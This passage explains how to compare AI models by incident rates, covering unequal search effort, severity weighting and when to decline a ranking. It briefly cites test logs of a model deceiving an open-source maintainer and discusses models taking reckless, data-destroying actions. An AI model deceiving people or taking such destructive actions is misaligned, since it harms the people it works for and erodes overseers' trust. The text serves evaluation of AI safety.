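AISI's logs of Mythos 5 trying to deceive an open-source maintainer are strong evidence that the model can behave this way, at least under the test's conditions. Comparing it with a rival also depends on how closely anyone has examined the rival.

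Suppose one of two models, A and B, deceives someone twice per million tasks and the other once per million, but nobody knows which is worse. Reviewers search 5 million of A's tasks and find at least one case. They would almost certainly have found one even if A were the better model, so the probability that A is worse rises only from 50% to 50.2%. B's lack of recorded cases adds no evidence, because nobody has searched its tasks. If the reviewers also searched 5 million of B's tasks and found no cases, the probability that A is worse would rise above 99%.

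### Weighting incidents by severity

Deleting a test file and deleting a hospital's records shouldn't count equally. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer one basis for weights by splitting the expected loss from a decision into three parts:

**expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average severity of the harm**

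The middle part depends on how much an automated system can do before someone stops it. For example, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. This split is a reason not to weight incidents by actual damage when ranking models by alignment. A reckless action that an operator's backup happened to undo reflects just as badly on the model as one that destroyed data, so the weight should depend on the damage the action could foreseeably have caused.

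The framework is still theoretical, and its case study is weak. Srivastava and Sah treat the $440 million as an expected loss and calculate from it a 98% chance of failure per deployment. But it was a single actual loss, which isn't enough to estimate how often such failures occur.

Weights can also decide the ranking. Suppose 27 of A's 30 incidents are minor and three are serious, while all 12 of B's are minor. If each minor incident counts as 1, A ranks first when a serious incident counts for less than 11, and B ranks first when it counts for more. Few people could justify choosing a weight of 10 rather than 12.

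A heavy weight on serious incidents also makes the ranking depend on very few incidents. If a serious incident counts as 100 minor ones, the three serious incidents make up 92% of A's total, so that total is about as uncertain as a count of three or four. It's usually better to publish separate rates for minor and serious incidents, along with the weight at which the order changes.

### When to decline to rank

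Mengesha and colleagues treat a refusal to give an estimate as a valid finding, because it shows which data are missing. They also suggest that a difference should be at least as large as the uncertainty around it. An analyst can set similar conditions for a ranking before looking at the results.

| Decline to rank if | Models A and B |
|---|---|
| Either model lacks a usable exposure figure | Both have one |
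| Unequal recording could plausibly explain the whole difference | A twofold imbalance would |
| A reasonable choice about merging, severity or the mix of uses reverses the order | Merging eight records does |
| Reviewers searched one model's logs much harder than the other's | Unknown |
| No order reaches a probability set in advance, such as 90% | The likelier order has 65% |

The analyst should not rank A and B yet. It would still be useful to publish both rates, their intervals and the 65% probability that B is worse, and to say that the next step is to find out whether B's eight records share a cause. If they don't, the probability rises to 92%, but the analyst would still need to check how each company records incidents before ranking the models.

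The certainty needed depends on the decision. A business that must choose now between two otherwise equal models could reasonably pick A on a 65% probability that it is safer. A regulator about to publicly name B as the less safe model should want much stronger evidence.
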